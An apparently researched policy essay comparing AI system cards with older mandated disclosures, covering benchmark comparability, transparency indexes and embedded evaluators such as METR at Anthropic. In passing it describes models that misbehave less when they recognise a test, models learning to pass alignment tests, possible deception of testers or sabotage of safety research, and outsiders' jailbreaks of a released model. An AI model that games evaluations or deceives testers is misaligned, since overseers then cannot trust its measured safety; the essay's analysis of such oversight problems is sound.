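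| Plant closings | Ineffective | Sixty days' notice is often too short to prevent a closure and doesn't create new jobs |

Mortgage disclosure could work without borrowers reading anything. Since 1975, banks have had to publish where they lend, and a 1989 law added the race, sex and income of applicants, including those the bank turned down. Few people choose a bank by these figures, but community groups could take them to regulators to object when a bank asked to merge with another. Under a 1977 law, regulators reviewing a merger consider how well the bank serves its local communities.

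In 1989 the Federal Reserve refused a merger for the first time on the grounds of the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977. In a 2002 paper, Fung and colleagues report that banks committed $8.8 billion in agreements under the act between 1977 and 1991, and more than $1 trillion between 1992 and 2000.

The top rating still looks too high. The 2004 paper itself cites a study by Bostic and Surette that found most of the increase in lending to minorities came from banks that the 1977 law did not cover. Bostic and Surette credited fair-lending laws, but also a strong economy and low interest rates.

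All eight ratings are informed opinions. Fung and colleagues judged embeddedness and effectiveness from much the same research, so a policy that seemed to work was likely to look embedded as well. The rating for restaurants relies on the Los Angeles study, whose main health finding has since failed to hold up. The researchers also chose mature, well-studied policies with strong public backing, which makes the eight an unusual group. They rated six of the eight at least moderately effective, but Bubb doubts that three-quarters of all mandates are.

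### Why some systems improve and others decay

A disclosure law typically places a large burden on a few organisations and gives a small benefit to many people. The political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed out that the losers then have much more reason to organise than the winners. This would suggest that companies will weaken a disclosure law once the scandal behind it has faded, and in the 2002 paper Fung and colleagues asked why that often doesn't happen. They judged six cases by whether more people came to use the information, and whether it became more accurate and covered more of the problem.

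Financial reporting improved in all three ways, but slowly. Congress gave the SEC the power to set uniform accounting standards in 1934. Until 1963, companies did not have to reveal which accounting policies they followed, and it took another decade to set up an authoritative standards board. Most reforms followed a crisis, such as the fall in conglomerates' shares in the late 1960s or Enron's bankruptcy in 2001. Between crises, large investors, analysts and stock exchanges kept up some pressure because their business depended on reliable accounts. The AI Disclosures Project's *Disclosures. I do not think that word means what you think* (2025) likens reporting by today's AI companies to accounting in the 1920s, before companies had common rules.

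Reporting on union finances hardly improved. A 1959 law, which followed Senate hearings on racketeering, made American unions report their spending so that members could spot corruption. For decades, members who wanted to see a report had to visit a government office or pay for copies by mail. The law covered 13 million members, but the Labor Department answered only about 8,000 requests in 1997. Most users of the reports were academics or business groups. Few groups within unions were independent enough of the leaders to demand better reporting. In 2000, government auditors estimated that a quarter of unions were delinquent in their reporting each year.

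The United States never started a national system for reporting hospital errors. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine estimated that these errors killed at least 44,000 Americans a year, and it recommended public reporting. Within months, hospitals and doctors who feared lawsuits and embarrassment had blocked the idea in Congress. Patients often don't know an error has happened to them, and they had no strong organisation to argue for reporting.

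The systems that improved had organised users, and some disclosers also stood to gain. Food companies preferred one national label to a different rule in every state, and makers of healthier products could charge more for them. These explanations are plausible, but they come from a handful of cases whose outcomes the researchers already knew.

Fung and colleagues count wider coverage as an improvement, while Ben-Shahar and Schneider would see it as another example of disclosure requirements that keep growing. Annual reports fit both descriptions. Over several decades, common accounting standards made companies' figures easier to compare, but much of the text that made the reports longer was repetitive. Wider coverage is an improvement only if the disclosures also become more accurate and more widely used.

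### When disclosers change more than readers

Ben-Shahar and Schneider judge a mandate by whether it helps people make well-informed decisions. That test misses much of the good disclosure seems to have done. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that disclosure often changes the behavior of disclosers more than that of readers, as it did with Europe's energy labels.

Another example comes from Washington, D.C., where drug companies had to disclose their marketing spending. That spending, which included gifts to doctors, declined between 2007 and 2010. In 2009 the names and earnings of the eight doctors whom the industry paid most for speaking became public. The next year, their payments fell significantly compared with those of the eight doctors ranked just below them, whose names had stayed private. Some of that fall was to be expected, because people at the top of a ranking one year tend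 to do less well the next.

Mandated disclosure doesn't always change companies for the better. One study compared five fast-food chains that had outlets in areas with calorie-labelling laws to four chains that didn't. Between 2005 and 2011 the five chains added healthier main dishes, but the average calories in their main dishes did not fall relative to those at the other four, presumably because their highest-calorie dishes gained calories. There is also some evidence that publishing executives' pay has pushed it up, because many boards want to pay more than the typical company does.

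Companies respond to disclosure requirements even when few people read what they disclose. One explanation is the telltale heart effect, in which managers imagine a larger audience than they have. Fung and colleagues suggest more practical reasons. Companies may act early because they expect customers or regulators to react. A safety or environmental manager who has failed for years to win support for a change may also find it easier to persuade colleagues once the figures will be public. Orts adds that companies have to review their own conduct before they can report on it.

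These explanations lead to different predictions. If managers are imagining an audience, the effect should fade as they discover that few people care. It should last longer if regulators and rivals are reading, or if preparing the report revealed a problem that was worth fixing anyway. The evidence can't show which explanation is right. In 2014, Loewenstein and colleagues knew of no field experiment that had followed readers and disclosers together, so their comparison of the two groups relies mostly on separate studies.

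### Six conditions

The theories and the older fields together suggest six conditions that make disclosure more likely to change behaviour:

1. The reader has a real choice. A worker who can't easily find another job gains little from learning that the present one is dangerous.
2. Disclosers report a comparable measure, so that a reader can tell which of two products or companies is better.
3. A capable intermediary reads the disclosure and can act on it, as community groups did when they took lending figures to bank regulators.
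4. Someone independent verifies the information. In one study of the data sheets that accompany hazardous chemicals, only 11% were accurate in all four areas that the researchers checked.
5. False or missing statements cost the discloser something.
6. The discloser is able to improve. An employer that has run out of money can't keep a factory open because it had to announce the closure.

The table compares the older fields with these conditions. The last column gives the main result.

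| Field | Real choice | Comparable measure | Capable intermediary | Verification | Cost for false or missing statements | Able to improve | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy notices | Partly | No | Few | Little | For broken promises, rarely for vague ones | Yes | Little for users |
| Company filings | Yes | Yes for the accounts, less for the text | Yes | Yes for the accounts | Yes, with gaps for omissions | Partly | Investors in larger companies probably gained |
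| Drug labels | Partly | Partly | Yes, doctors | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Some warnings changed prescribing |
| Restaurant grades | Yes | Within one city | Hardly needed | Yes, but inspectors can be lenient | Doesn't apply, since inspectors write the grade | Yes | Customers responded, but the health benefit is uncertain |
| Toxic-release reports | Rarely | Partly, since pounds don't measure danger | Yes | Little | For failing to report, rarely for poor estimates | Yes | Releases fell, but by less than companies reported |
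| Food labels | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Trans fat fell sharply, and diets changed modestly |

The entries on verification and legal penalties are the most certain, because they mostly describe rules and inspections. Those on choice, intermediaries and the ability to improve are judgements, and reasonable people could disagree with several of them. For example, someone who dislikes a website's privacy policy can usually leave, but may not find a better policy elsewhere. A drug company can't remove a side effect from an approved drug, but it can recommend a lower dose or stop selling the drug. The "What changed" column also simplifies disputed evidence, especially for restaurants.

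No field meets every condition, but disclosure can have an effect without all of them. Few people could choose a home or a job based on nearby toxic releases, and hardly anyone checked the figures, but factories reacted because newspapers and campaigners could rank them. Privacy notices also have expert readers, but they contain no common number that those readers could use to rank companies. Verification seems to matter most for showing whether an improvement is real, which is why the fall in trans fat is more convincing than the fall in reported toxic releases.

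The list is based on the same fields as the table, so the table can't test it. The other policies that Fung and colleagues studied provide a rough check. Notices of plant closings are simple and easy to verify, but workers have few options and employers rarely change their minds, so the notices achieved little. Mortgage reports meet most of the conditions and probably did some good.

Hospital report cards are harder to judge. Fung and colleagues thought the cards might eventually work because patients and insurers both want safe hospitals. But after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing heart surgery results, one study found more operations on healthier patients, and other research suggested that some report cards discouraged surgeons from operating on the sickest. Surgeons can lower their published death rates by operating more safely or by turning away patients who are likely to die.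 Adjusting the rates for how ill patients were would reduce the incentive to turn the sickest away, but some physicians complained that the published figures were poorly adjusted.

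## Who can use a system card, and for which decisions

A developer usually publishes one system card for everybody. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) points out that one report is unlikely to satisfy investors, governments, campaigners and AI researchers, because they make different decisions and so need different information from AI companies.

### Consumers and business buyers

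People choosing an AI subscription mostly want to know whether a model can do what they need and what it costs, and they can find out both without opening a system card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) covers the new models' speed, price and performance before safety. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) advises readers to use Fable 5.2 for long or difficult tasks, and says it won't be appreciably better than the less powerful Opus 5.5 for most household purposes.

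A system card could help with some choices that these sources don't cover. Before letting a teenager use a model, a parent might look up how it responds to users who talk about self-harm. But in Anthropic's June card, those results depended on special instructions that the company used on its own website, so the parent would have to work out which score applied to the teenager's app. It is unclear whether any consumer has chosen a model this way.

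A business has more at stake and can pay someone to read the card. For example, a company that wants a model to handle incoming email could check how often instructions hidden in a message take control of the model. The card is most useful when the developer has tested the buyer's intended task, which is easier to do for a narrow tool than for a general-purpose model.

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, explain that organisations can use its published error rates to decide how suspicious an image must look before the software flags it, and when to involve a human reviewer. The classifier caught about 61% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 85% to 90% for other groups. A platform that knows this can send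 more borderline images to reviewers. Rodriguez and colleagues wrote within days of the release, and they describe what organisations could do with the figures, not what any had done.

Business customers may also push developers to disclose more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their openness, and the top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. But none of the three makes a frontier model, so they may disclose more because they have fewer secrets to protect.

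A December 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to request model, system or data cards from companies selling them language models, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. The cards must summarise the training process, the risks and safeguards, and the model's benchmark scores.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) applies the memo to the department's own purchases. Since May, vendors have had to supply basic documentation with every language model, and more for riskier uses. A vendor that breaks the rules can lose the contract.

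A contracting officer therefore has a concrete reason to open a system card. But the rules are meant to ensure that models are truthful and politically neutral, so the officer may skip the pages on weapons. Lawfare also criticises the White House memo for giving vendors flexibility over what they provide and letting them evaluate themselves. The rules require agencies to collect documents, but they don't show that any agency has bought a different model because of one.

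### Researchers, rival developers and journalists

Safety researchers can use a card to decide which of a developer's conclusions to accept and which to challenge. In the biology tests for Anthropic's November model, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model's help, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. With figures like these, Mowshowitz could check Anthropic's judgement that the model fell short of its threshold. He agreed with the judgement but described the company's method as gathering a lot of data and then judging by "vibes".

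The best-documented case for rival developers is the hidden safeguard in Fable 5. Once they learned about it from the card, they could complain and stop relying on the model for AI development. A developer can also copy a competitor's tests, or use the card to see how little the competitor is doing and do no more.

Journalists and campaigners can compare a card with a developer's earlier promises. In February, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). California law requires large developers to publish such frameworks and follow them. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research once the model posed a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI put its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in that category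 but, according to the Midas Project, released it without the safeguards.

OpenAI had written in the system card that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test of this ability and relied on substitutes. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous, but a lawyer at Encode, another campaign group, replied that it didn't look ambiguous to him. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating.

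The dispute was possible because OpenAI had published both a rule and an explanation of how it applied it. A customer choosing a coding tool would probably have ignored the disputed sentence.

### Governments

Officials can use a card to decide whether to investigate a developer, what to test themselves and what to put in the next law. However, the US government apparently relied on information from outside the card when it acted against Fable 5. On 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the government had ordered it to suspend access for anyone who wasn't a US national.

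The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so the reasons for it are uncertain. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's warning about a jailbreak (a way to get a model to ignore its safeguards) alarmed the Commerce Department. Britain's AI Security Institute had also announced that it had found a jailbreak within a few hours of getting access.

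Both warnings came from outsiders who had tried to break the model's safeguards. A system card can include only the weaknesses the developer knows about by the release date, and people keep finding new ones after that. For an official deciding whether a model is too dangerous to leave online, a new test by someone outside the company may be more useful than the developer's card, even one several hundred pages long.

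### Harm to people who are not customers

Much of a frontier model's system card concerns dangers to people who may never use the model. In its September card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Most victims of such a weapon would be strangers to both Anthropic and the customer who misused the model.

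Better-informed buying can't remove this kind of risk. Suppose loose safeguards on a model create a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone uses it to start an epidemic costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $100 million a year. A biotech company could save $200,000 a year by choosing this model, because a competing model with strict safeguards keeps blocking its harmless work. If the company reads both system cards and chooses the strict model to reduce the risk, it gives up those savings, but the epidemic is just as likely because an attacker can still use the loose one. Buyers could help only through a boycott large enough to change the developer's mind.

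Informed buyers could even make models less safe. In the September card, Anthropic warned that Fable 5.1 would still block some harmless requests and that its safeguards were more likely than those of Opus 5 to interrupt users. Customers who want fewer interruptions can use this information, which gives a developer competing for them a reason to loosen its safeguards. The incentive is better for risks that customers bear themselves, because a company whose model leaks its files or deletes its database will want a safer one next time.

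System cards resemble toxic-release reports more than other older disclosures in who uses them. The people who breathe a factory's emissions rarely buy its products, so the reports worked, to the extent they did, through newspapers, campaigners, investors and embarrassed managers. Factories also estimated their own emissions, as AI developers run their own tests. Company filings, like system cards, have expert readers, but an analyst who spots bad news in an annual report can profit by selling the shares, while someone who spots a weak biology safeguard usually gains little beyond something interesting to publish.

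The resemblance breaks down over measurement. Campaigners could at least rank factories by pounds released, but system cards have no equivalent unit.

### The same test under different conditions

AI developers often run different tests, and Campsie and colleagues found that even developers who report the same test may use different versions, tools or settings. One example involves SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports. For each task, a model has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 74.5%, and two days later OpenAI announced 74.9% for GPT-5.

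Anthropic had used all 500 tasks, but OpenAI had used only the 477 it had validated on its own computers. GPT-5's score of 74.9% on those tasks means it solved about 357. If it had failed all 23 missing tasks, it would have scored 71% on the full set, well behind Claude. If it had solved them all, it would have scored 76%. It needed to solve 16 of the 23 to match Claude's total of about 373. At its usual success rate it would have solved 17, so the two models were probably about equal, and buyers could learn nothing from the published lead of 0.4 points.

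That calculation corrects for only one difference. Each company also chose which tools its model had and how much computing it could use on each task, and readers can't correct for those choices with arithmetic.

Safety tests are even harder to compare because many are specific to one company. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) reports tests of whether the model would produce forbidden content, using cases that OpenAI's existing models had handled badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates are therefore not typical of everyday use, and compares them with those of its own earlier model. Another developer could test a more dangerous model on ordinary requests and report far fewer errors.

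Models may also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Suppose two developers each have a model that misbehaves in 2% of tasks, but never when it recognises a test. The first developer's tests are artificial, and its model recognises half of them, so the developer measures a rate of 1%. The second developer's tests are more realistic, and its model recognises only a tenth of them, so the developer measures 1.8%. A newspaper that ranked the models by this score would wrongly rate the second as worse because its developer used better tests.

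Developers don't even name the sections of their documentation consistently. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined documentation for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. Software can match up the headings fairly easily, but it can't make different tests comparable.

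Common tests would help, but they become less useful as models improve. Once most models score close to 100%, small differences in score mean little, and replacing the test with a harder one makes it difficult to compare new models with old ones. Campsie and colleagues also note that many company-specific tests exist because the standard ones no longer measure what developers are worried about. A law that fixed the list of tests would need frequent revision.

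### Indexes that grade developers

Some organisations try to solve the comparison problem by grading the companies. The best-known example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies from system cards, research papers, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades for each company.

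In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies from A to F, but without inspecting them as a restaurant inspector would. It says it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, so a developer could raise its grade with a false statement in a system card. The reviewers also decided for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence, so a small gap between two companies' grades may not mean much. Because the grades cover whole companies, including their military work and their views on regulation, a hospital can't use a C+ to judge whether a particular model suits it. The July edition used evidence only up to 3 June, six days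 before Anthropic published its 319-page card.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only disclosure. It gives a company one point for each of 100 items it discloses, from the energy used in training to the policy on reporting misuse. A company with an unsafe model can score well if it is open about the model. In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one.

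The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Much of the drop may come from changes to the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the list of items, made several harder to satisfy and added new companies. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

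There is better evidence that the index has made companies disclose more. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked developers to submit reports, and 14 did. On average, each company revealed information on about 17 items that it had not made public before. These companies responded to an intermediary by publishing more, which did not necessarily make their models safer.

Mamirov and colleagues automated the grading. Their software searches the web for documentation, and three language models vote on whether each topic is covered in detail, only mentioned or absent. Grading the documentation for 50 models cost less than $3. The results differ greatly from the human graders' results.

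| Index | What it grades | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Transparency Atlas (2025) | Coverage of topics in public documents, with extra weight on safety | About 80% | About 80% |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index (December 2025) | Disclosure of 100 specific items | 14 out of 100 | In a middle group that averages 36 |
| AI Safety Index (July 2026) | Safety practices, as judged by experts | F | C+ |

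Some of the gap is legitimate, because about a third of the Transparency Index's points are for training data, computing and other inputs, which xAI hardly discloses, and the score is for an older model, Grok 3. But Campsie and colleagues also thought xAI had published little of substance before August 2026, so 80% looks too high. When three AI models all rate a topic as covered "in detail", they may have made the same mistake. A company that wants good publicity can also choose which index to quote.

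The models an index covers may be out of date by the time it comes out. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the other models behind the December scores, including Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5. Developers had replaced all of these by the following autumn. The scores are still some evidence of a company's habits, which is probably enough for an investor or a legislator but not for someone choosing between current models.

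### Summaries written by AI

A reader with a specific question can give the card to an AI model and ask it. Language models have produced useful summaries of company filings, and a system card is a similar sort of document. But the model may leave out something important or make something up.

In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), researchers had a language model rearrange 48 model cards from Hugging Face to fit a standard template. Half of the rewritten cards kept at least 93.8% of the original items. About one section or subsection in ten contained something invented, mostly in the less technical parts. When the software wrote new cards from a project's files, 54% were entirely correct and most of the others had a few minor mistakes.

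Rearranging a short card is easier for software than summarising a long one, because nothing has to be left out. A three-page summary of a 319-page card leaves out 99% of the text. Anthropic's own staff apparently left the paragraph on the hidden safeguard out of their June summary, and an AI model asked for the main points might well have done the same. The model would probably have found the paragraph if asked whether Fable 5 ever gave worse answers without telling the user, but most readers wouldn't have thought to ask.

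In 2025, Wan and colleagues used AI agents to look for company disclosures and found the agents helpful, but still checked every item by hand. Models have improved a lot since then, so an ordinary reader could now check less, perhaps by asking for page numbers and looking up the two or three claims that matter. This can catch invented claims but doesn't reveal what the AI's summary left out.

### Tests and proposals for shorter formats

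The other way to save readers time is to write them a shorter document. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed a short card that sets out an AI system's benefits, risks, safeguards and data, largely in checkbox tables. They tested it on 235 people in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public.

The participants read about two imaginary supermarket systems, one that recognises customers' faces at the checkout and one that reads number plates in the car park. Each person got the short card for one system and a longer report for the other. After reading each document, they wrote a 50 to 250 word email for or against the system. Two of the researchers marked the emails out of 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

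| Group | Average mark with the report | Average mark with the card | Time with the report | Time with the card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

The card helped every group, and members of the public with the card wrote better emails than compliance experts with the report. These differences are large, but the marking scheme gave the highest marks to emails that covered risks, data, benefits and safeguards, which are also the card's main headings, so the card more or less gave people an outline. The marks don't measure whether anyone made a better decision, and because the systems were imaginary, there was no right answer to compare against.

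The long report can't have been very long, since people took under ten minutes on average to read it and write an email. Condensing a real system card would mean leaving out much more, and even in this study one developer worried that "there may be something missing in the big picture". Bogucka and colleagues want to keep the full report, and their card has a code that readers can scan to open it. They also cite an earlier experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues, in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand than a long one but trusted the AI slightly less after reading it.

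Campsie and colleagues summarize frontier models on Pokémon-style trading cards, which also show gaps in each developer's reporting. They present this as an experiment in making models easier to compare. It would be interesting to use Bogucka and colleagues' test to compare these cards with a real system card.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, has published a more political proposal. In *AI Model Facts*, Perault suggests requiring developers of base models to publish a brief fact sheet with the release date, the training data cutoff date, the supported languages, the location of the company's headquarters, links to its terms of service and perhaps scores on well-established benchmarks. Disclosing anything further, including safety tests, would be voluntary.

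Perault argues that wider mandates favour large companies, because a startup may have no lawyer to check disclosures that carry penalties for mistakes. He also thinks many of these mandates would be unconstitutional. American courts let governments compel businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, but they have struck down or blocked California laws that required technology companies to give opinions on disputed subjects, such as the risks their products pose to children.

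The first argument is weaker against a law like California's, which imposes its heaviest requirements only on large frontier developers. The second is a serious objection to including a statement like "the risk is very low", but a much weaker one to including a test result. The share of abuse images that OpenAI's classifier caught, for example, is as factual as a release date and considerably more useful. Developers could therefore include measured safety results in a fact sheet without having to predict the future.

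Perault's list might help a consumer find a recent model that works in Portuguese, but it omits weapons, cyberattacks and hidden safeguards. Its benchmark scores would also mislead people in the same way as the SWE-bench results unless the law specified the test conditions. Mamirov and colleagues propose a list of 20 to 30 items that comes closer to what researchers and officials need. It includes the known areas of risk and the exact name of each benchmark, in a form that software can read.

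The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, is working on disclosures for a different audience. Its draft recommendations, which were open for comment in September 2026, cover what companies should say about AI in their financial, sustainability and other public reports. Sam Wallace, who works there, and Dunstan Allison-Hope, who advises it, think benchmark scores mean little to investors, who would learn more from a plain account of where a company's biggest risks are and who is responsible for managing them.

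Investors can also influence a developer directly by refusing to fund it. An investor who expects an accident to lead to lawsuits or a government ban has a financial reason to ask about harm to people who have never used the model. That reason weakens for the very worst accidents, because a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1 trillion, however much damage its model does.

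## Who checks a system card, and whom it protects

Anyone who relies on a system card trusts the developer's account of its own model. In older fields of disclosure, somebody often checks such accounts or punishes false ones. The FDA reads a drug company's trial data before approving the label, and buyers of newly issued shares can sue over a false prospectus. Outside checks and legal penalties have begun to apply to system cards, but so far both cover only part of what the cards contain.

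### Three gaps in AI disclosure rules

Shen and colleagues studied a related kind of disclosure, the training data summaries that developers must publish under California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act. They describe three gaps between what such rules are meant to achieve and what they actually achieve.

A specification gap occurs when a rule requires information that can't serve the rule's purpose. For example, AB 2013 requires a company to state whether its training data include copyrighted works. A novelist who wants to know whether the company trained its model on her book would learn almost nothing from that statement. She would need a right to ask about her specific book, and no current rule gives her one.

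System cards have this gap too, partly because nobody knows exactly what to specify. California requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, but it doesn't prescribe any tests. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because they don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Evaluators have no rules for deciding whether a risk is "very low" like the ones auditors have for deciding what counts as a sale. A model may also have learned during training to do well on alignment tests, so a good score can be accurate and still mislead.

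AB 2013 is hard to enforce, and what companies write under it is even harder to check. The law names no agency to enforce it. It would most likely be enforced through California's unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Testing a model can't establish what was in its training data, because a model can memorise a book without quoting it and can complete a passage word for word without having seen it in training.

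This gap is narrower for system cards. Anyone with access to a released model can repeat some of the tests, although Simula found several of Anthropic's best scores impossible to check. But cards also make claims about things only insiders can see, such as how much a model speeds up the company's own research.

Even an accurate disclosure may change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. A customer who objects to copyrighted training data has no alternative if every good model depends on it. Nor can a customer avoid a danger that all frontier models share by switching between them. Shen and colleagues therefore want rules that serve journalists, academics and nonprofits who can interpret the disclosures for everyone else.

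### METR inside Anthropic

Some claims in a system card can be checked only by people with inside access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic would instead let outsiders see the information and publish their conclusions. In October 2026 it announced that it had started giving staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees also received company equipment and a place to work.

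Anthropic chose METR. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require it to remove certain sensitive findings.

METR had been working at Anthropic since 12 August on a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the models for free.

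The study showed what inside access can reveal. In August, Anthropic had published a Risk Report, separate from its system cards, in which it acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

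Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 as easily as 1.97. A longer public report would have helped only if Anthropic had chosen to include the estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

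METR's own estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed was also uncertain. It was based mainly on an index of benchmark scores, and other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave speeds from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't judge most of the reasoning behind METR's assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The public therefore knows roughly how much is missing, which readers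 of a system card usually don't.

Research speed is especially awkward to disclose because the evidence of danger also shows how to build better models. Other subjects may need less redaction. METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

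Reviews of this kind probably also change what a developer publishes. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic then sent a revised version, and METR expected the public version to follow. In two more reviews published in May, METR (2026) also anticipated changes to a public risk report. This looks like a discloser responding to a single expert reader, though Anthropic might have made some of the changes anyway.

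Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

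Gyges wrote in September, before METR's November reports. Those reports weaken the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic, since METR publicly disputed the company's wording on a sensitive subject. The point about power still holds, because METR could say publicly that "less than two" was a poor description but couldn't make Anthropic change the sentence.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is also paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors follow established standards, and a public board inspects their work.

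### OpenAI's assessors and the White House accord

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published its terms in detail, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the lab's access is not comparable to an employee's. The terms for Apollo in the table come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from press reports.

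| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each member of the team | OpenAI |
| Size or length | Six people, with continuing access | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Six people for four months |
| What it may see | Internal tools and systems, much as an employee would | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and records of past runs | Training, testing and internal use of models, within agreed limits |
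| Who can redact | Anthropic, for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce finds that an unreleased model deceives its testers, the committee will learn about it, but the public may not. Transluce takes no payment, and it can publish which requests for more access OpenAI refused.

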